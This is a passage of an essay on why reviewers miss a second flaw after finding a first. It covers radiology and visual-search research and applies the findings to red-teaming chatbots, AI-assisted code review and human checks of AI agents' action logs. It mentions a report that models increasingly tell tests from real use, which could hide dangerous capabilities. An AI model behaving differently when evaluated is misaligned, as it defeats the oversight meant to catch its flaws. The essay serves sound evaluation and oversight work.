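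A tester whose pay depends on this score has no reason to look for the other nineteen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $500 for each forbidden behaviour a tester can produce. Producing a new behaviour takes four hours on average, but finding a second way to produce the same one takes only an hour, because the tester already knows where the chatbot is weak. The second way earns nothing, so the tester moves on. If the company instead paid $500 for every distinct weakness, the tester would earn $500 an hour by staying with the first behaviour, compared with $125 an hour by moving to a new one. The tester would then explore the first behaviour thoroughly and might never get to the others.

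If a bounty program pays only the first outsider to report a given weakness, anyone who finds one has a reason to report it immediately instead of investigating how far it extends. They can keep looking afterwards, but if the company treats closely related weaknesses as duplicates, they have more to gain by looking elsewhere. A contest with a single prize for the first success gives everyone a reason to stop once someone has won.

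Managers can also end the search after a successful attack because they do not want to hear about more flaws. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One tester's team found that it could interfere with the sensors connected to AI weather-forecasting software. The defending team could not fix the problem, and the company's leaders, who were furious and wanted the defenders to win, ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that letting the defenders win would avoid a lot of trouble later.

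The timing of the tests helps explain this reaction. Red-teaming often started only after the company had built the product, sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay.

Other testers were limited from the start. One worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the system to repeat them, and another discussed only assigned keywords with colleagues. A harmful answer that contains none of the listed words may not count as a flaw in such a test. Another interviewee thought that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for weaknesses related to that training and become less creative. This resembles the perceptual set that radiologists may develop after finding an abnormality, except that the tester's search narrows before they have found anything.

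These interviews show that organisations cut red-teaming short, but not how often. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the researchers recruited some interviewees through others. The published findings don't discuss testers who choose to stop after their first success.

Developers who rely on a short list of successes may therefore be overconfident, and testing is getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

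Neither Ren and colleagues nor Chouldechova and colleagues measured what testers miss after a first success, so the effect of these payment rules on real testers remains a prediction. An experiment could test it with two versions of a chatbot, one with an easy weakness and a hard one, and the other with only the hard one. Half of the testers on each version would earn a fixed fee for reporting everything they found in three hours, and the other half would earn a single reward for their first success. If fixed-fee testers used the full three hours but still found the hard weakness less often when the easy one was present, payment could not explain the gap. If the gap appeared only among single-reward testers, the company could probably close it by changing how it pays.

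## Review protocols that reduce later misses

Asking reviewers for complete lists, and paying for them, does not help those who read everything and still miss a flaw. Other remedies might, but most of the evidence for them comes from research on different kinds of error. Only the first three rows of this table rest on experiments about subsequent search misses:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
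|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Stopping early, or looking only for flaws like the first | Subsequent misses on chest X-rays |
| Describing the search aloud | Looking at a flaw without recognising it | Subsequent misses on chest X-rays |
| Removing the first flaw and looking again later | Memory still occupied by the first flaw | Subsequent misses among letter shapes |
| Broader instructions | A task that covers too few kinds of flaw | Unexpected abnormalities on CT scans |
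| Separate passes for different kinds of flaw | Looking only for flaws like the first | Rare targets among pictures of objects |
| Reading before opening the AI's list | Trust in the machine | Code review and brain scans |
| Different reading orders | Attention that fades towards the end | Code review |
| Independent second reviewer | Chance, and blind spots that differ between reviewers | Mammograms, and AI reviews of papers |

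### Checklists and thinking aloud

According to Adamo and colleagues, Tuddenham suggested in the 1960s that radiologists could avoid these misses by searching each film in a fixed pattern, such as left to right. Checklists apply the same idea. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) advises radiologists to use one and to search again after dealing with the first finding. The trials of checklists in radiology give this advice little support.

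The trials began with *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), which examined whether readers fail to recognise the second abnormality or recognise it and then dismiss it. Twenty readers viewed 58 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, describing aloud what they were looking at and what they suspected. Unexpectedly, and unlike in earlier experiments, the nodule did not reduce the area under the ROC curve. A count of abnormalities that readers missed in only one version still showed an effect, though a smaller one. The researchers suggest that talking made the readers more deliberate and systematic. This explanation seems to rest on a comparison with the earlier experiments, so differences between the groups of readers may have contributed to the result.

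Perhaps the readers had made up an informal checklist to help them talk, so Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 radiologists a formal one in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* ("SOS" stands for satisfaction of search). The checklist was a booklet with a page for each X-ray, and the radiologists had to report on every area listed, such as the lungs, heart, abdomen and bones. The nodule again did not reduce accuracy, but the average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked. Accuracy seemed to be lower even on X-rays without the nodule.

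A checklist can close the gap between the two versions of an item by making reviewers worse at the easier one. Suppose reviewers report the missing ownership check 60% of the time when it is alone and 45% of the time when it is beside a bad name. If a checklist lowers the first figure to 45% and leaves the second unchanged, the subsequent search miss effect disappears, but reviewers catch the missing check less often overall. Any test of a remedy should therefore report both hit rates as well as the difference between them.

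The researchers concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending the checklist. Its fixed order may have disrupted the radiologists' own way of searching, and they had to look away from the X-ray to use it. AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade report on the trial, reports that 18 of the 20 found it tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using a checklist had been less accurate than the others.

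Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, tried to fix the second problem with a spoken checklist, so that radiologists could keep their eyes on the image. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without a nodule. When the nodule was present, the average number of other abnormalities they correctly reported fell from 21 to 17, and their false alarms about such abnormalities fell from 17 to 13. This is mainly a criterion shift, although one of the four measures of accuracy also fell significantly. A checklist can make radiologists look at a particular area, such as the ribs, without making them more willing to report a doubtful finding there.

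Beginners may benefit more from checklists. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, compared 20 medical students who used a checklist with 20 who had none. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of them, and those without it found 41.9%. The students rated the checklist as moderately helpful and moderately time-consuming. The experiment measured the total number of abnormalities found, so the checklist may have helped as much with first finds as with later ones.

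The most encouraging result concerns a different problem, missing targets that are rare and loosely defined. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020), people memorised three particular pictures, such as a photograph of one mug, and three categories, such as animals, then searched small groups of objects for any of the six. They missed about 30% of the objects that belonged to a category, and occasional reminders of the targets did not help. When they had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets in every search, they missed 18%.

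People took about 8.5 seconds per display with the full list and roughly three seconds when they gave only two answers, though some of the extra time went on clicking. Part of the improvement may have come from objects in the categories being more common in the checklist experiment, where they appeared in 18% of displays, compared with 10% in the others. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because in an earlier experiment without a checklist, people missed 23% of these objects even when they were as common as the particular pictures.

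The list did not eliminate possible subsequent misses. People missed 1.3% of the specific pictures when one was present and 4.5% when two were present.

The radiologists' lists named places to look, while Nartker and colleagues' list named things to find and required an answer about each. That difference could matter for code. "Check the database code" only names a place to look. To answer "Which line checks that this customer owns this invoice?", a reviewer has to notice if no such line exists. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this difference is why one list worked better. A code change can also go wrong in far more than six ways, so a reviewer could answer such questions only about the few flaws that would do the most harm.

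### Taking the first flaw away

If the first flaw occupies working memory, removing it should help reviewers find others. In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search* (Cain and Mitroff, 2013), people did better on the rest of the search when a target they had found disappeared or took on a colour that stood out from everything else. They did no better when an ordinary distractor replaced it. Cain and Mitroff conclude that the memory of a found target interferes more with later search than its appearance does.

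Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, then split the search in two. When someone clicked on a T, the display vanished and later returned without that T, so that the person could search it again. In one experiment it came back after half a second. In six others it came back after three to five searches of different displays. The table shows how often people found pale Ts:

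| When the display returned | Searchers | Pale T alone | Pale T after a dark one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half a second | 12 people at a university | 60% | 50% |
| After three to five other searches | 58 people at a university | 61% | 61% |
| After three to five other searches | 29 airport security officers | 60% | 63% |

The order of finds, which the researchers did not correct for, probably explains some of the ten-point gap in the first row. People got another 15 seconds in both arrangements, so extra time doesn't explain why the gap disappeared. The gap was still absent when the researchers put a distinctive photograph behind each display, told people that displays would return, and marked the returning ones with a coloured border. Cain and colleagues think that the searches in between clear the first target from memory.

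People still missed about 40% of the pale Ts because the delay removed only the extra misses caused by the first find.

American airport officers already do something similar with luggage. When they see a suspicious item on the X-ray, they take it out and scan the bag again. The experiment suggests this is a good idea, although the officers in it were looking for letters, not weapons. The letters were also hard to remember, whereas someone who returns to a familiar image might recall the first search. Cain and colleagues advise testing the method in each field before adopting it.

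As far as is known, no one has tested the equivalent for code or text. The reviewer of the invoice change would report the bad name and wait for the agent to correct it. After reviewing three to five other changes, they would reread the whole file as if for the first time. This requires a second full reading and delays deployment.

In a quicker variant, based on the result with colours, the reviewer could mark the bad name in a bright colour and keep reading without stopping to work out a better one. This is also a guess, because the experiment used shapes, not code.

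### What reviewers are told to look for

Telling reviewers to expect more flaws takes almost no effort, but it may not help. Warren Reed and colleagues tested something close to this in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011). Their 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and most were told to expect a different number of abnormal X-rays each time. When they expected more abnormal X-rays, they spent longer on each image and looked at more places in it, but there was no evidence that their accuracy changed.

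That experiment varied how many X-rays would be abnormal, but a reviewer who has just found one flaw needs to know how likely the same item is to contain another. Stothart and Brockmole found that people who expect a second target search longer and miss fewer targets. Those were differences between people, though, so telling reviewers to expect a second flaw may not have the same effect.

Widening the task seems to reduce misses much more. Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room* describes experiments in which Williams, Drew and colleagues gave radiologists a chest CT scan that showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. When the task was to look for lung nodules, two-thirds of the 50 radiologists missed the mass and a third missed the lymph nodes. When the researchers asked for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

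These were not subsequent search misses. Radiologists who found more nodules were no more or less likely to miss the mass, which suggests that the narrow task, rather than the nodules, caused the misses. Similarly, a code reviewer told to check that customers can download their invoices may never consider whether strangers can download them too. Williams suggests that radiologists assess the whole scan before searching for specific abnormalities.

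A company could also ask for separate passes, one for security and another for names and style. Researchers have proposed the same for luggage, with one search for guns and another for bombs. But people may answer both questions after a single search. Nartker and colleagues tried separate questions in another experiment, asking people first whether any of the particular pictures were present and then whether anything from the categories was. People still missed 35% of the objects from the categories. They took a little over two seconds on the first question and about one on the second, and when they reported one of these objects, they usually seemed to have noticed it already.

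People searched hardest during the second question when they had just found something, which is the opposite of early termination. No display in that experiment contained two targets, so the experiment could not measure subsequent misses. The result suggests that a security pass needs its own time and has to produce something, such as the line numbers of the ownership checks, or reviewers will sign off again based on their first reading.

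### Readings that do not share the same blind spots

If reviewers read the code before opening the AI's list of problems, the list can't influence that first reading. Tufano and colleagues found more overlap between reviews that began with ChatGPT's list, which is one reason to read the code first. The radiologists who read brain scans before seeing the software's marks could still add the aneurysms it had found. Neither experiment compared the two orders directly, however, and reviewers who read first spend time finding flaws the AI would have pointed out.

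Directing attention to the most likely places can backfire even when the guidance is good. Radiologists sometimes inject a dye that makes possible abnormalities stand out on an X-ray. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which X-rays taken with the dye led to more subsequent misses than plain ones, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

Changing the order of the files helps reviewers catch flaws in the ones that usually come last. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, 61% of reviewers found a corner-case flaw when it was in the first file and 36% found it when it was in the last. If two reviewers work independently at those rates and read the files in the same order, at least one of them would find such a flaw 85% of the time in the first file and 59% of the time in the last. If one starts from the end instead, the figure is 75% for both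 files. The average improves by only about three points, but no file consistently gets poor attention. With a single reviewer, changing the order only moves the misses to other files.

A second reading by someone else is more useful than a second reading by the same person, because people tend to repeat their own misses. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In displays with one easy and one hard target, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% compared with 6.8%). Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't think to check who owns an invoice on the first reading will probably not think to check it on the second, even after a break.

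Two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram at the hospital where some members of Chotai's team work. The team's article describes two cancers that one reader overlooked and the other reported. Individual cases can't establish how much second readers reduce later misses, but these illustrate how they can. The second reader must not see the first reader's comments, because they could be distracted or conclude that the search is over. The drawback is that each review takes twice as many people.

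Tests of AI reviewers give some indication of how much additional readers contribute. In the test with 100 planted errors, Litvak ran several general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no further errors. Combining different systems caught 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system.

Even so, the systems' misses were far from independent. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and each system had missed them at random, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. In fact, all eleven missed seven in 100. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Newer models may catch some of these, but adding more reviewers of the same kind is a poor way to find a flaw that none of them checks for.

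More reviewers also produce more comments. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made 3,641. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the original papers had flaws of their own, so nobody knows how many of the comments were right. A person using the combined list would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper, many of them duplicates.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

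A company can't tell whether these protocols work unless it knows how many flaws its reviewers miss. It can estimate this by planting known flaws. Suppose it plants 20 in a month's code changes, and its reviewers report 14 of them, or 70%. If the reviewers also report 35 real flaws, and they are equally good at finding both kinds, the changes contained about 50 real flaws, of which about 15 got through.

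That estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 seeded flaws. The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the number of missed flaws between about 5 and 42. Seeded flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that the models found them too easily, and he had to delete information from the papers to make the test hard enough. The equivalent for code is to remove something, such as an ownership check, as well as inserting errors such as a bad name.

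A company could measure subsequent misses by planting the same subtle flaw in two matched versions of each change, only one of which also contains an obvious flaw. It would need about 170 reviews of each version to detect a drop of 15 percentage points in how often reviewers catch the subtle flaw. A large company could complete that many within months, but a small one might never do so.

If the company seeds flaws, someone has to make sure they are all removed before the code goes into service. Finding a planted flaw can also make a reviewer miss a real one. Airports have the same problem when they test officers by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Cain and colleagues recommend scanning those bags again afterwards. The company should also have someone review each seeded change again after the planted flaw is removed.

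Evidence is mixed on whether planting flaws keeps reviewers alert when real ones are rare. In the laboratory, short bursts of common targets, with feedback, countered the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. But when Lewis and colleagues added known cancers to lists of mammograms, it did not help radiologists detect others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds*.

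Companies can also use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of missed flaws without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers read the same large change independently. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so they probably found about half of all the flaws. If 10 is half, there are about 20. In general, the estimate is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap:

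*12 × 10 / 6 = 20*

The two reviewers found 16 different flaws (12 plus 10, minus the 6 they shared). The estimated total is 20 (12 times 10, divided by 6), so about 4 remain unseen. The estimate is unreliable with numbers this small. An overlap of 5 would give 7 unseen flaws, and an overlap of 7 would give 2. A false alarm that only one reviewer reports also raises the estimate, so someone has to confirm each flaw before counting it.

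The more serious problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the change also contains ten omissions that neither reviewer would ever notice. Their counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and 14 flaws remain instead of 4. The estimate also comes out too low if an obvious flaw draws both reviewers away from the same subtle one, or if both lose interest before the last file, because their lists then overlap too much. Giving them opposite reading orders can make the estimate too high. If each reads only the half they started with, their lists don't overlap at all and the formula divides by zero.

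The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. An estimate of 15 unseen flaws is a good reason to review the change again, but zero may only mean that the two reviewers think alike and so miss the same flaws.

### A protocol for a code change

Nobody has tested the following steps as a set. The full procedure would be too much work for a change that only alters the colour of a button, but it suits changes that affect money, personal data or access to accounts, such as the one that lets customers download invoices.

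1. **Ask for every flaw.** The instructions should name the harms that matter, including strangers reading customers' bills, and ask for a complete list before any decision to approve or reject. The broader task in the CT experiments is the best evidence for this. If a design problem means that most of the code will disappear, the reviewer can stop there, but the redesigned version needs a complete review of its own.

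2. **Read all the code before opening any comments.** This keeps the AI's list from deciding where the reviewer looks. The support is indirect and comes mainly from the experiment with ChatGPT's lists.

3. **Mark each flaw and keep reading.** The reviewer highlights `getAllInvoices`, writes a few words and leaves the choice of a better name until later. Cain and Mitroff's result with coloured targets suggests that this might free some memory, though nobody has tried it with code.

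4. **Answer a few questions about what must be there.** For the invoice change, one would be "Which line checks that the invoice belongs to this customer?" The reviewer gives a line number or reports the check as missing. Nartker and colleagues' experiment supports requiring an answer to each question, and the omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's test are a reason to ask about missing code. The questions come after the free reading because the radiologists' checklist may have disrupted their usual search.

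5. **Open the AI's list and check it.** Software found most of the additional aneurysms that radiologists had missed, so the list is worth having. The reviewer confirms each comment before passing it on to the agent.

6. **Review the repaired change from the beginning, after other work.** Three to five other reviews in between would match the delay that worked with letters. The reviewer reads the whole change again, including the lines the agent says it did not touch.

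7. **Give the riskiest changes to a second person.** They start from the last file and do not see the first reviewer's comments. The company can then compare the two lists to estimate how many flaws remain.

### A protocol for an agent's action record

Suppose an agent has spent a day moving a shop's customer accounts to a new system. Its record contains several hundred actions, including database changes, emails to customers and refunds. If the reviewer sees that the agent is still doing damage, they should stop it immediately and then review the rest of the record.

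1. **Write down what the agent was allowed to do, and what it had to do.** The reviewer does this from the original request, before reading the agent's own summary. People recognised more wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although a later version of that display hardly improved accuracy.

2. **Divide the record into parts and set a minimum time for each.** Radiologists who found nodules on some slices of a CT scan spent less time on the others. A minimum for each part would prevent a suspicious refund in the morning from using up the time meant for the afternoon. Nobody has tested whether this reduces misses.

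3. **Separate errors that follow from the first one.** If the agent copied the wrong customer list at 10 a.m., the reviewer marks all the emails it sent from that list as one problem and concentrates on actions that did not depend on the list. This follows from how agents' errors spread, and not from any experiment on reviewers.

4. **Give a yes or no for every action that is hard to undo.** For each refund, deletion and message to a customer, the reviewer records whether the agent had permission. Requiring an answer for each target reduced misses in Nartker and colleagues' experiment, but it also made each search much longer, so routine actions such as opening a file don't get one.

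5. **Look for steps that are missing.** A record lists what the agent did, so a backup that it never made leaves no entry to catch the eye. The reviewer works through the requirements from the first step and finds the action that satisfies each one.

6. **Leave the record and come back to it.** After a different piece of work, the reviewer rereads the parts in which they found nothing, with the known problems hidden. For records that involve payments or personal data, a second person should do this instead, starting from the last part. The evidence is again the experiment with letters, and a day's record is much easier to remember than a screen of Ts, so the break may work less well.

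7. **Test reviewers on copies of old records.** The company adds an unauthorised refund to one copy, and both a refund and an obvious error to another, then compares how often different reviewers report the refund. Using copies means that nobody cancels a real customer's payment because of a planted one.
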